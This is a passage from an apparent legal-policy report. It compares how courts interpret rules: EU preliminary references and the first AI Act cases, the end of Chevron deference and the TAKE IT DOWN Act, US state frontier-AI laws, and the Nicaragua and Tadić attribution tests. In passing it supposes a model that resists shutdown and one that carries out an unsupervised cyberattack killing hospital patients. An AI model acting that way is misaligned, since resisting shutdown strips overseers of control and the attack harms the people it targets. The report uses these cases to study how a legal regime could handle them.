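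Italy's Council of State later referred a tax dispute to the Court of Justice twice, partly because its judges feared personal liability under Italian law if they refused to refer it. In June 2026 the Court replied that judges who give reasons for refusing are not personally liable merely because they refused, outside exceptional cases such as a denial of justice. The Court's digest for that month adds that a national court must justify its view that other courts would also find the answer obvious, but does not have to prove that they would read the rule the same way.

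The state may have to pay for a wrongful refusal, but only under certain conditions. *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises two judgments of September 2026 on those conditions. A Romanian farmer could not recover damages because the rules on measuring farmland protect the EU's budget and give him no rights. Former employees of a Portuguese airline had a better case because the rule they relied on protects workers when a business changes hands. The ban on AI-generated intimate images protects identifiable people, so a victim could probably also show that the rule gives them rights. The Portuguese employees, however, were still before the courts in 2026 over jobs they had lost in 1993, and Portugal's Supreme Court had refused to refer their case in 2009.

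### How long an answer takes

Preliminary rulings have averaged roughly 16 to 18 months in recent years, and difficult cases take longer. The IPKat's *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025) reported in May 2025 on a Hungarian reference about Google's Gemini chatbot. The advocate general delivered his opinion 18 months later, and the judges normally rule some months after that. The national proceedings before and after the reference also take time.

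Since October 2024, the General Court has answered references in certain specialised fields, such as value added tax and customs, to reduce the Court of Justice's workload (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). Those fields do not include AI.

The Court of Justice usually answers in three to five months under its urgent procedure, but the procedure covers only asylum, border control and cooperation in criminal and civil justice. The Court uses it mostly for people in detention and for disputes about children. A European arrest warrant case from late 2025 had completed the procedure by 12 February 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Monthly case law digest February 2026*, 2026). A company's challenge to a ban on its photo editor would not normally qualify. The judge hearing the case could ask for an expedited procedure, which is open to any field, but the Court rarely grants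 it.

### Regulators cannot ask

Only a "court or tribunal" may refer a question, and most regulators are neither. The Court of Justice refused to answer questions from Greece's competition authority in 2005 and Spain's in 2020. An authority that opens its own investigations and then decides them is not as detached from the case as a judge would be. The test is otherwise not very demanding. A 2025 post on the blog EU Law Analysis criticised how much easier it is to count as a court under Article 267 than to meet the separate standard of judicial independence in the EU treaties. But a safety institute that tests models and decides no disputes would still fail the Article 267 test.

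A market surveillance authority that is unsure what "reproducible" means can therefore ask the Commission or the AI Board for advice, but it cannot ask the Court, so it has to choose a reading and wait for somebody to sue. (A company that receives a decision from the AI Office can go straight to the General Court.) Relying on lawsuits probably affects which readings the judges see. A company facing a ban has the money and the motive to challenge a strict reading, but a lenient reading reaches court only if a victim or campaign group brings a case, and victims may not know which app produced the image.

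National courts also cannot refer hypothetical questions to the Court of Justice. In the Gemini case, a Hungarian publisher claimed that Google had used its articles without permission, and two of the four questions referred concerned the training of AI models. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the Court to reject those two as hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, but analyses them in case the judges disagree. The rule against hypothetical questions keeps judges from legislating, but it works badly for red lines because regulators and developers need to know where a line is before anyone crosses it.

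### The first references on the AI Act

The first two references that cite the AI Act both came from the Sofia District Court, and neither concerns the prohibitions in Article 5.

In C-806/24, Yettel, a telephone company, sued a customer who had not paid his bills. Inside Global Tech reports that he argued the company's automatic billing fell under Article 86 of the AI Act. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when a decision that significantly affects them uses the output of a high-risk AI system. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions. The Bulgarian judge asked, for instance, whether a court may demand the source code, and whether lawyers or senior judicial officers with "high moral and ethical standards" must be involved in such systems. Several other questions are about subscription fees and have no clear link to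 AI. The notice repeatedly mentions an "Article 5" in references to two consumer protection directives.

The reference has serious weaknesses. It is doubtful that billing software is a high-risk AI system, or even AI. And when the judge sent the questions in November 2024, Article 86 was not due to apply until August 2026.

C-245/25 is a dispute between two insurers. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), the software at issue simulates a road accident from data that an expert enters, and the expert used it for a report on which the court would base its judgment. The judge asked ten questions, including whether such software is high-risk and how much of its workings the expert has to explain. On the second question, EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* points out that experts can hardly use commercial software in court if they have to disclose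 the whole algorithm, but if they don't, the software company's licence effectively determines how much anyone can learn.

EU Law Radar doubts that the software is high-risk if the Act is read literally, because the Act covers systems that assist a judicial authority, and an expert is not a judicial authority. Another question relies on Article 101 of the EU treaty, which prohibits cartels and has no obvious bearing on an expert's software. The judge also asked whether a court may seek an interpretation of rules that do not apply yet. A yes would help with future AI bans, because the first ruling could come sooner.

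Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argued in May that neither reference could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86. He still treated both as open, and EU Law Radar listed C-245/25 as pending in early August. The Sofia court's record is a reason for some caution about the outcome. In December 2025 the Court of Justice rejected another of its references, in a case between Yettel and the same customer, as manifestly inadmissible because it gave too little information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). An early reference on Article 5 could fail in the same way if the referring judge did not establish what the AI system did and why the Court's answer mattered.

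### Germany's refusal in 2020

Preliminary rulings produce a single reading only if national courts accept them. On 5 May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to.

The case concerned a programme under which the European Central Bank (ECB) had bought more than €2 trillion of government bonds since 2015. German claimants argued that the programme was economic policy, which the EU treaties leave mainly to member states. The German court referred the question to the Court of Justice in 2017, as Article 267 requires, and the Court of Justice upheld the programme in its *Weiss* judgment of December 2018. The German judges then decided, by seven votes to one, that the Court of Justice had not seriously examined whether the programme's economic effects, such as those on savers, were proportionate to its aim. They called the ruling incomprehensible and held that it did not bind Germany.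 Unless the ECB showed within three months that the programme was proportionate, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part.

The institutions involved then avoided a confrontation. The ECB let the German central bank pass documents to the government and parliament, parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The Commission began proceedings against Germany in June 2021 and closed them that December, after the German government formally recognised the authority of the Court of Justice. But the German court has never withdrawn its claim that it can reject a Court of Justice ruling. In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal went further and declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution.

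The German position rests on a serious argument that the EU has only the powers its members gave it, and that an EU court that alone decides how far those powers go can in effect extend them. The Court of Justice replies that EU law cannot be the same everywhere if each of 27 constitutional courts may reject the rulings it finds unconvincing. The German court rejects rulings only when they obviously and seriously exceed the EU's powers, so it would be unlikely to reject one on what "realistic" means. It would be more likely to reject a ruling that applied an AI ban to an intelligence agency, since the treaties leave national security to the member states.

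### What an AI treaty would need

A worldwide AI ban could in theory have its own version of Article 267. States would have to accept the central court's jurisdiction when they joined, because a state already in a dispute would have strong reasons to refuse. Getting states to agree to this would be hard. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain, and not the United States or China, accepts the general compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The EFTA Court is a milder model. It gives courts in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway advisory opinions on the European market rules that those countries share with the EU. National courts usually follow these opinions, but the three countries are small and want to stay in that market, so rival powers would have less reason to cooperate.

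Even with compulsory jurisdiction, the model depends on national judges. An EU ruling has force largely because the national court that asked for it then gives a judgment that binds the parties, including its own government. Where judges cannot realistically rule against the government on security, they would refer few questions that are awkward for it, and the answers might change little.

Seventeen months is also too slow for AI models, since developers may replace a model several times before a ruling arrives. The ruling on what a ban means would still apply to the next model, but any harm from the first would already have happened. An AI court would need short deadlines and the power to order a temporary halt. It should probably also take questions from regulators and safety institutes before a release, which the Court of Justice does not. The WhatsApp case suggests that a board of regulators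 could save time by deciding within weeks and leaving the court to review the decision afterwards. Countries would have to accept being outvoted, however. Ireland accepted this in the EU, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China letting a majority of other countries decide whether its best model is legal.

The court would also need technical expertise. Court of Justice judges are lawyers and generally take the facts from the national court. In the Gemini case, Szpunar had to presume that the chatbot had used the publisher's articles in its answers. A presumption may be good enough for a copyright dispute, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model resists shutdown. Europe's Unified Patent Court partly solves this problem by adding technically qualified judges to some of its panels. An AI court could do the same and have safety institutes run the tests, while deciding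 for itself how many failures amount to a breach.

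## The end of Chevron deference: US courts and agencies reading AI prohibitions

When a federal judge in the United States is unsure what a statute means, the judge picks a reading, and the loser can appeal to one of twelve regional appeals courts, whose decision binds only the federal trial courts in that region. The judge cannot in practice ask the Supreme Court during the case, as a European judge can ask the Court of Justice. For forty years, Chevron deference kept US courts' readings more consistent by requiring them to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine in June 2024, so courts will read newer federal rules on AI without it.

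### Chevron's two steps

The 1984 case *Chevron* concerned the Clean Air Act, which applied strict permit rules to "stationary sources" of pollution. The Act left unclear whether a source was one piece of equipment or a whole plant. The Environmental Protection Agency let states choose the whole plant, so a factory could add a boiler without the strict permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld the agency and gave judges a method with two steps, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the ruling that ended the doctrine, describes as follows:

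1. The court asks whether Congress has directly addressed the precise question. If it has, the court applies the statute, whatever the agency thinks.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the court accepts the agency's reading as long as it is a permissible one, even if the judges would have chosen another.

The agency thus became a lead interpreter, a body whose reading the others must follow. It could also change its reading, and from 2005 the new reading could displace an earlier court ruling unless that court had found the statute unambiguous.

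Peter Strauss, a law professor at Columbia, explained in 1987 why Chevron deference made federal law more uniform. The Supreme Court then heard about 150 cases a year, far too few to resolve every disagreement among the appeals courts. But each agency is responsible for its statute nationwide, so if every appeals court accepts the agency's reading, the law is the same everywhere even if the Supreme Court never takes a case on it. His argument is probably stronger now, since the Court hears only about 60 cases a year.

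After 2001, Chevron deference applied mostly to rules an agency had adopted after public consultation and to its formal rulings in individual cases, so a guide on an agency's website would rarely qualify.

### What replaced it

In *Loper Bright*, a federal agency wanted herring boat owners to pay up to $710 a day for the observers who monitor their catches. The fisheries statute did not address who should pay in that fishery, and two appeals courts deferred to the agency. The Supreme Court set both judgments aside because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". It held that even an ambiguous statute has a best reading, which judges must find for themselves.

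Agencies keep some influence in three ways:

- Courts still give an agency's reading the respect it earns. Under *Skidmore*, a 1944 case, its weight depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time it is. A judge who finds it unpersuasive can reject it.
- Congress can give an agency discretion. A statute may tell an agency to define a particular term, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and gave reasons.
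- Courts still defer to agencies on policy choices and on many findings of fact. They uphold findings from formal agency proceedings, for example, if substantial evidence supports them.

A year later, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, the Court considered whether the Hobbs Act, a 1950 law, made some agency interpretations binding on trial courts. Under the Act, only appeals courts can review the validity of certain agency orders, and challengers normally have 60 days to sue. A medical practice had sued over unwanted fax advertisements. While the case was pending, the Federal Communications Commission decided that the law on junk faxes did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the trial court thought it had to follow that decision. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a trial court hearing an enforcement case must interpret the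 statute itself, with appropriate respect for the agency's view, unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. The United States has 94 federal trial courts, so many of them may now rule on whether an agency has read a statute correctly before an appeals court does.

### How often agencies won

Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* examined 1,558 agency interpretations that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in decisions citing *Chevron*. The courts upheld 71% of them. Agencies won 77.3% of the time when the court applied *Chevron*, 56.0% under *Skidmore* and 38.5% when the court gave no deference, according to the Federalist Society's *Chevron Deference in the Circuit Courts*. When a court reached step two of *Chevron*, the agency won 93.8% of the time.

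These figures also give a rough idea of how deference affects uniformity. If two appeals courts decided independently at those rates, they would agree on whether to uphold the agency's reading about 88% of the time at step two, but 53% without deference. Real courts would agree more often, because they hear similar arguments and read each other's judgments.

The gap between the standards probably overstates the doctrine's effect. Judges chose which standard to apply, and some may have chosen Chevron because they already agreed with the agency. Courts also used the doctrine unevenly. The appeals court in Washington applied it in 88.9% of the cases in the study, and the one in Cincinnati in 60.7%. When courts invoked Chevron, agencies won 83% of cases in the First Circuit, in New England, and 66% in the Ninth, in the West, according to a review on Jotwell.

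The evidence since 2024 is thinner. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, studied decisions that applied *Loper Bright*. Agencies won on the meaning of their statutes in 57% of those cases, compared with about 70% under *Chevron*, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*. That report also describes courts as "all over the place" in how they apply *Loper Bright*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) accepts that agencies win less often but takes this as a sign that judges are doing their job again. However, a Justice Department lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* called agency win rates "pretty consistent" so far.

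Comparing 57% with 70% requires care because the older figure comes from a different set of cases and the administration changed in January 2025. A lower win rate also doesn't prove that courts disagree with each other more, since they could all be rejecting the same readings.

### The Take It Down Act

The nearest U.S. federal equivalent to the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It deals with publishing the images, while the EU's ban deals with the systems that make them. Anyone who knowingly publishes a realistic AI-made intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent commits a crime if they intend or cause harm and the image is not a matter of public concern, among other conditions. The Act calls such an image a "digital forgery". Platforms must also remove real and AI-made images within 48 hours of a valid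 request.

The Justice Department interprets the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) interprets the removal duty, although both parts use the same definition of "digital forgery". If a criminal court held that a reasonable viewer could tell a certain kind of image from a real photo, platforms would have a good argument for leaving such images up. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that the Act defines neither "knowingly" nor "publish".

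The FTC has enforced the removal duty since 19 May 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). Its first readings of the Act are broad. Its guide for businesses tells platforms to give each removal request an identifying number, though the Act does not mention one. The law firm alert *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* describes similar advice in the FTC chairman's letters to platforms as "beyond the plain text of the statute".

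The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 nudification sites. In the letter, dated 20 May, FTC staff treat such a site as a "covered platform" that needs a removal process. That reading is plausible if the site shows its pictures to the public, because the definition includes services that regularly "make available" intimate images without consent. It is harder to defend if the site sends the picture only to the customer who ordered it, because the removal duty covers images "published on" the platform. The staff add that the letter is not a formal determination, and the FTC does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act yet.

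This guidance probably would not have received Chevron deference even before 2024, because the FTC issued it without public consultation or a formal ruling. A court today can give it Skidmore respect, which depends partly on the agency's reasoning, but the guide contains little reasoning.

### One picture in two sizes

Suppose a woman reports an AI-made nude of herself to a photo-sharing site. The site deletes the picture and every file that matches it exactly, but other users have posted smaller versions that look the same to a viewer. The Take It Down Act requires "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies" but does not define "identical", so it is unclear whether the site must remove the smaller versions too. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists the duty to find copies among the Act's uncertain points.

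Suppose also that the FTC has the power to make rules under the Act and, after public consultation, adopts one saying that "identical" covers any copy that looks the same to an ordinary viewer. The site leaves the smaller pictures up, and the dispute reaches appeals courts in San Francisco and New Orleans.

If the Act and the rule had existed in 2015, both courts would probably have found "identical" ambiguous and the FTC's reading permissible. The site would then have had to delete the smaller pictures everywhere. But one court could still have decided at Chevron's step one that "identical" plainly means an exact match, and rejected the FTC's reading.

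Today each court has to find the best reading. The San Francisco judges might accept the FTC's reading, because otherwise anyone could defeat the law by resizing a picture. They could add that *House Report 119-82* describes the duty as covering "known copies", without the word "identical". The New Orleans judges might answer that Congress wrote a test based on what a viewer sees for digital forgeries, which must be "indistinguishable" from a real image to a reasonable person, but chose a different word for copies. They would consider the FTC's rule respectfully and reject it.

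If the site missed 100 smaller copies and each counted as a violation, it could owe up to $5.3 million in one region and nothing in the other. A large platform would probably apply the strict reading nationwide to avoid running two filters. A site that profits from such images would have more reason to fight in the region where the courts favour it. The Supreme Court could settle the disagreement, but it might wait years for a suitable case.

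Congress could have prevented the split by telling the FTC to define "identical". The phrase "reasonable efforts" might give the agency some discretion, since *Loper Bright* mentions "reasonable" as a flexible word. But here the word describes what platforms must do, so a court could easily conclude that it gives the FTC none.

### Uniformity or stability

The Supreme Court answered the uniformity argument by saying that courts had applied Chevron inconsistently and that a uniform reading has little value if it is wrong. It also dismissed a study showing that Chevron made judges agree more, because step two is supposed to favour the agency. That is a fair reply on whether judges can identify ambiguity consistently, but a company that needs one answer across the country benefited from judges agreeing at step two.

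Whether an agency's expertise justifies deference is a closer question. FTC staff could learn which matching tools catch resized pictures and how often those tools delete innocent ones, while a judge hears mainly what the parties present. The majority replied that courts have always handled technical statutes and can still use what the agency knows. That reply seems adequate for "identical", because the dispute is mostly about what Congress meant. It would be less convincing for a ban on "dangerous capabilities", where the choice of test largely determines what the term means.

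The best argument for *Loper Bright* is stability. Under Chevron, a new president's FTC could have replaced the rule on resized pictures with an exact-match rule, and both courts would probably have accepted that too. Similarly, the Federal Communications Commission changed its legal classification of internet access in 2015, 2017 and 2024 as control of the White House changed, until an appeals court in January 2025 used *Loper Bright* to decide the question itself.

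That example may be unusual. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*, Lisa Bressman and Kevin Stack found that, in decisions of the appeals court in Washington, agencies rarely reversed a reading once the court had upheld it under Chevron. Judges' politics can also affect results. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB’s Court Tests* (2026) reports that since March 2021 the federal labour board has won 70% of its appeals before panels with a majority of Republican appointees and 81% before panels with a majority of Democratic appointees. The new system makes a reading more stable within each region, but companies may face different readings in different regions. A court's mistake is also harder to correct than an agency's.

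### Export controls

*Loper Bright* matters much less for the export controls on advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes these controls under a 2018 statute that gives it wide discretion, so disputes are mostly about the Bureau's own regulations. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts can still defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulation. The 2018 statute also exempts most of the Bureau's work from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that *Loper Bright* is based on.

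A chip maker that is unsure whether a sale needs a licence asks the Bureau, and is unlikely to sue an agency whose licences it will need again. As a result, there is a single national reading, but a new government can quickly replace it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the system.

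### Three state laws and the attempt to override them

California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most advanced AI models, and all three define catastrophic harm similarly. California's September 2025 law covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing such risks, so it is not a red line in the strict sense.

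Different officials will interpret these definitions. California's attorney general enforces its law and the state's emergency office receives incident reports, while New York gives a role to its financial regulator. Chevron never applied to state statutes. Each state's highest court makes the final decision on what that state's law means, and the US Supreme Court cannot choose between their interpretations.

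Suppose a model acting without human oversight carries out a cyberattack on three hospitals, and 20 patients die at each over two weeks. A California court might count this as one incident with 60 deaths, which exceeds the threshold, while a court in another state, reading the same phrase, might count three incidents with 20 deaths each. Both readings would stand, so a developer would have to plan for both.

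Congress could remove the problem by replacing the state laws with a federal one, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot override a state law by itself. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal law that would override many of these state laws.

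If Congress enacted a single federal definition, the Supreme Court would have the final say on its meaning, whereas no single court has the final say on all three state laws. But until the Court took a case, the federal appeals courts would each interpret the definition independently, unless Congress expressly let one agency decide what counts as a "single incident".

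## Effective control or overall control: two international courts, two tests

The best-known disagreement between two international courts was over when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group it supports abroad. No court could settle it, whereas the US Supreme Court can choose between appeals courts that read a statute differently.

A state is responsible for what its own army does, even when soldiers disobey orders. A rebel group is not part of the foreign government that pays and arms it, so lawyers need a test for attribution, meaning whether the group's acts count as that government's own. If rebels murder prisoners and the murders are attributable to the sponsor, the sponsor has broken the laws of war and owes reparation for the deaths. Otherwise it is responsible only for what its own officials did, such as supplying the weapons. Both courts made attribution depend on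 the sponsor's control of the group, but they disagreed about how much control was required.

### Nicaragua: effective control

During the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued in the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. It claimed, among other things, that the US was responsible for the contras' killings of prisoners and civilians, torture, rape and kidnapping.

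In its judgment of June 1986, the Court distinguished the contras from a smaller group of Latin American operatives whom US agents paid and supervised. These operatives had mined Nicaraguan ports and attacked oil installations on American instructions, so the Court attributed the attacks to the US. The Court asked whether the contras were so dependent on the US, and so fully under its control, that the law should treat them as part of the US government. It found that they were not. It then asked whether the US had "effective control" of the operations in which the alleged abuses took place.

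This test is demanding, because even general control over a force that relied heavily on American support would not have been enough. Nicaragua had to show that the US had "directed or enforced" the abuses themselves, and it could not. The US would have been responsible for burning down a clinic if an American officer had ordered contras to do it, but not if he had provided their pay, maps and fuel and they had then chosen to burn it themselves. The Court did hold the US responsible for its own part in the war, because arming and training the contras broke the bans on using force against another state and on intervening in its affairs.

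### Tadić: overall control

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, or ICTY (1999), rejected this test in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb tried for crimes against Muslims in north-western Bosnia in 1992. The UN Security Council had created the tribunal to try individuals, so no state was a party to the case. But some charges were for grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, which a person can commit only in an international war, so the role of the government in Belgrade, the capital of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (by then just Serbia and Montenegro), was important.

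On 19 May 1992 the Yugoslav army formally withdrew from Bosnia, but a Bosnian Serb army went on fighting the Bosnian government. Tadić could be guilty of grave breaches only if the war was still international, which depended on whether that army was acting for Yugoslavia. In 1997 the trial judges applied the effective control test and acquitted him on those counts.

The appeal judges looked first to the law of war. The Third Geneva Convention refers to militias "belonging" to a party to the conflict, which implies some control over them but not how much. The judges therefore turned to the general law on state responsibility. The prosecution had objected that this law had no bearing on a criminal trial, and proposed that any "demonstrable link" between the army and Belgrade should be enough. Tadić's lawyers conceded that he would lose under that test. The judges rejected the objection, reasoning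 that whether a group acts for a state is a preliminary question, and that logically the answer is the same whether it is used to decide if the state is responsible or if the war is international.

That put them in direct conflict with *Nicaragua*, and they gave two reasons for departing from it. One was that attribution is meant to stop states from acting through other people and then disowning them. If a state hires a man to blow up a power station, it makes sense to require proof that the state told him to do it. But an organised group has a chain of command that its members normally obey. The judges thought a state that controls such a group should answer for everything the group does, just as it answers for its own disobedient soldiers. Otherwise it could avoid responsibility by not giving specific orders.

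The judges' other reason, which they considered decisive, was that courts had not required specific instructions when they dealt with organised groups. In February 1979, for example, Iranian revolutionary guards forced an American named Kenneth Yeager out of his home and held him in a hotel before he left the country. A claims tribunal later attributed these acts to Iran without asking whether anyone in the government had ordered them.

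Under the "overall control" test, an armed group's acts are attributable to a state if the state pays and equips the group and also coordinates its military activity or helps with its general planning. The state need not order any particular crime. The judges kept the stricter requirement for individuals and unorganised groups, whose acts are attributable only if the state gave specific instructions or publicly approved the acts afterwards.

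The appeals judges found that Belgrade had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army in 1992. They also found Tadić guilty on nine more counts, according to the ICTY's press release *Tadic Case* (1999). Seven were grave breach charges on which the trial judges had acquitted him.

### Bosnian Genocide: the Court's answer

Bosnia had meanwhile sued Belgrade in the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention. The most important part of the case concerned Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims in July 1995 (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*). Under the overall control test, Bosnia would not need to prove that Belgrade had ordered the killings.

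In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), the International Court of Justice followed *Nicaragua* instead. It found that the Bosnian Serb army was neither formally part of the Yugoslav state nor completely dependent on it, since the army's leaders had differed with Belgrade over strategy and kept some real independence. The Court also found no proof that Belgrade had given instructions for the massacre or had effective control of the operation. It held by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide.

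The Court gave several reasons for not following the tribunal. It valued the tribunal's findings on the guilt of the people it tried, but did not feel bound by its views on general international law, which the tribunal had not needed to settle to try Tadić. The Court thought overall control might well be a suitable test for whether a war is international, and took no position on that. But it thought that using the test for attribution made states responsible for too much. It relied instead on Article 8 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which it held to reflect customary law. Under Article 8, a group's conduct is attributable to a state if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The Court required control over the operation in which the crime took place.

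The Court still held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide. It was enough that Belgrade had influence over the killers and did not use it. The Court also found that Serbia had failed to cooperate with the Yugoslavia tribunal, notably by not arresting the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić. But it awarded no money, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian pressure would have stopped the killings.

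### The Bosnian Serb army under both tests

Evidence of Belgrade's support counts differently under the two tests. The prosecution in *Tadić* argued that Bosnian Serb soldiers still received their salaries from Belgrade after May 1992, and that their army had the same structure and ranks as Belgrade's. A German court that convicted another Bosnian Serb in 1997 found that weapons and vehicles were still arriving from Belgrade at the end of May 1992, and that the Bosnian Serb headquarters kept a liaison office there.

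Pay and weapons are not enough under either test. Evidence that Belgrade also helped to plan or coordinate the war satisfies overall control, but effective control requires something more, such as an order to attack a particular village or to kill the prisoners taken there. The results are therefore different for both of the questions that came before judges:

| Question | Effective control | Overall control |
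|---|---|---|
| Was the war still international after 19 May 1992? | No, by implication (trial judges, 1997) | Yes (appeal judges, 1999) |
| Did Serbia commit genocide at Srebrenica? | No (International Court of Justice, 2007) | Possibly; the Court did not decide |

The last answer is uncertain because the tribunal examined 1992 and the Court examined July 1995. Belgrade was still paying some of the army's officers in 1995, which would have helped Bosnia's case, but the disagreements over strategy suggest that Belgrade had less say in the army's plans by then. If Bosnia had proved overall control at the time of the massacre, Serbia would have been responsible for the killings as if its own soldiers had carried them out.

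### Are these separate questions?

The Court's suggestion that the two tests can coexist is attractive because the two questions have such different consequences. Classifying a war as international mainly brings more protective rules into force and lets courts punish more crimes. Attributing a massacre to a state makes the state responsible for it, so it is reasonable to require a closer connection between the state and the perpetrators.

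Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who presided over the *Tadić* appeal, had already made a similar point in a separate opinion. He thought his colleagues did not need to review *Nicaragua*, because the only issue was whether Belgrade was using force through the Bosnian Serb army. A state can fight a war through an allied army without being responsible for every crime that army commits.

Antonio Cassese, an Italian law professor who had sat on the *Tadić* appeal, rejected this reconciliation. Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, argued that the tribunal knew the two questions were different. It had found nothing in the law of war about the degree of control required, so it deliberately borrowed the law of state responsibility. In his view, courts may do this whenever they need another field's rules to decide a case, just as human rights courts sometimes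 apply criminal law. He added that if the Court thought the tribunal had misstated the law of state responsibility, it had to show that from the practice of states and courts.

Cassese also accused the Court of circular reasoning. In 1986 it announced the effective control test without citing any practice. The International Law Commission then relied on *Nicaragua* when it wrote Article 8 and its commentary, and in 2007 the Court relied on Article 8 to confirm its own test. This is his strongest point, because repeating a rule does not show that states follow it, and the Court offered little other evidence.

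His evidence for overall control is less convincing. *Tadić* relied mainly on four cases, and in none of them was a state held responsible for the crimes of a rebel army it sponsored abroad. Two of the cases, including Yeager's, involved a state's own auxiliaries or revolutionary guards acting on its own territory. The third, *Loizidou*, concerned the authorities in northern Cyprus, where Turkey had many troops. The fourth was the German trial, in which the judges, like the tribunal, had to classify the Bosnian war.

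The legal scholar Marko Milanović had already argued that these cases do not support the test. He wrote that *Yeager* was about people performing government functions, and *Loizidou* was about whether Turkey had jurisdiction in northern Cyprus. Cassese replied that both courts still had to decide whose acts these were, and that neither had required specific instructions. But he admitted that the judges in *Loizidou* had inferred Turkey's control over the local authorities from its control over the area.

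Both sides also have practical arguments. Cassese pointed out that states deal with terrorist groups in secret, which makes it nearly impossible to prove who ordered a particular bombing. The effective control test would therefore let most sponsors of terrorism avoid responsibility for the attacks. But the overall control test could make a government responsible for a massacre it neither wanted nor knew about, and could give the victim's government an argument for striking back at the sponsor. The duty to prevent genocide partly fills the gap left by the effective control test, since a state can breach that duty without controlling anyone, but many other crimes have no equally broad duty.

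### Where the two tests stand now

In practice, courts have mostly divided the two questions as the International Court of Justice suggested. The International Criminal Court, a permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals, adopted overall control for classifying wars. It used the test in its first judgment, in the 2012 case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. It found that the conflict in which his militia fought was not international, because there was too little evidence that a foreign state had overall control of the armed groups involved. In 2022 a Dutch court used the same test in the trial over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. The court found that Russia had overall control of the separatists there, so the war was international.

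The International Court of Justice has not adopted overall control for attribution. The European Court of Human Rights often asks a third question, whether a state controls the territory where an abuse took place. In *Loizidou*, it described Turkey's hold on northern Cyprus as "effective overall control". Despite its wording, the phrase refers to neither the effective control test nor the overall control test.

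This division has made conflicting results less common, but the disagreement about the law remains. The tribunal held that the same test applies to both questions, while the Court held that the tests can differ. A government that helps plan a rebel army's campaign still cannot be sure whether a court would hold it responsible for that army's crimes.

### Why nobody could settle it

The International Law Commission's study of fragmentation used *Tadić* and *Nicaragua* as its example of two institutions reading the same general rule differently. It left open which reading was right, and according to a footnote, the facts of the two cases might explain the difference. But it did not treat overall control as a special rule for Yugoslavia, because the tribunal had set out to replace the Court's test altogether.

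The study identified two problems with such a disagreement. People and states cannot predict how official bodies will react to what they do, and their rights depend on which body hears the case. National legal systems deal with this through appeals. International law normally has no higher court to appeal to, so the study gave two other remedies. States could make new law, or the institutions could coordinate their decisions. The study did not develop these further because the Commission had set institutional questions aside. It came out in April 2006, ten months before the Court responded to the tribunal.

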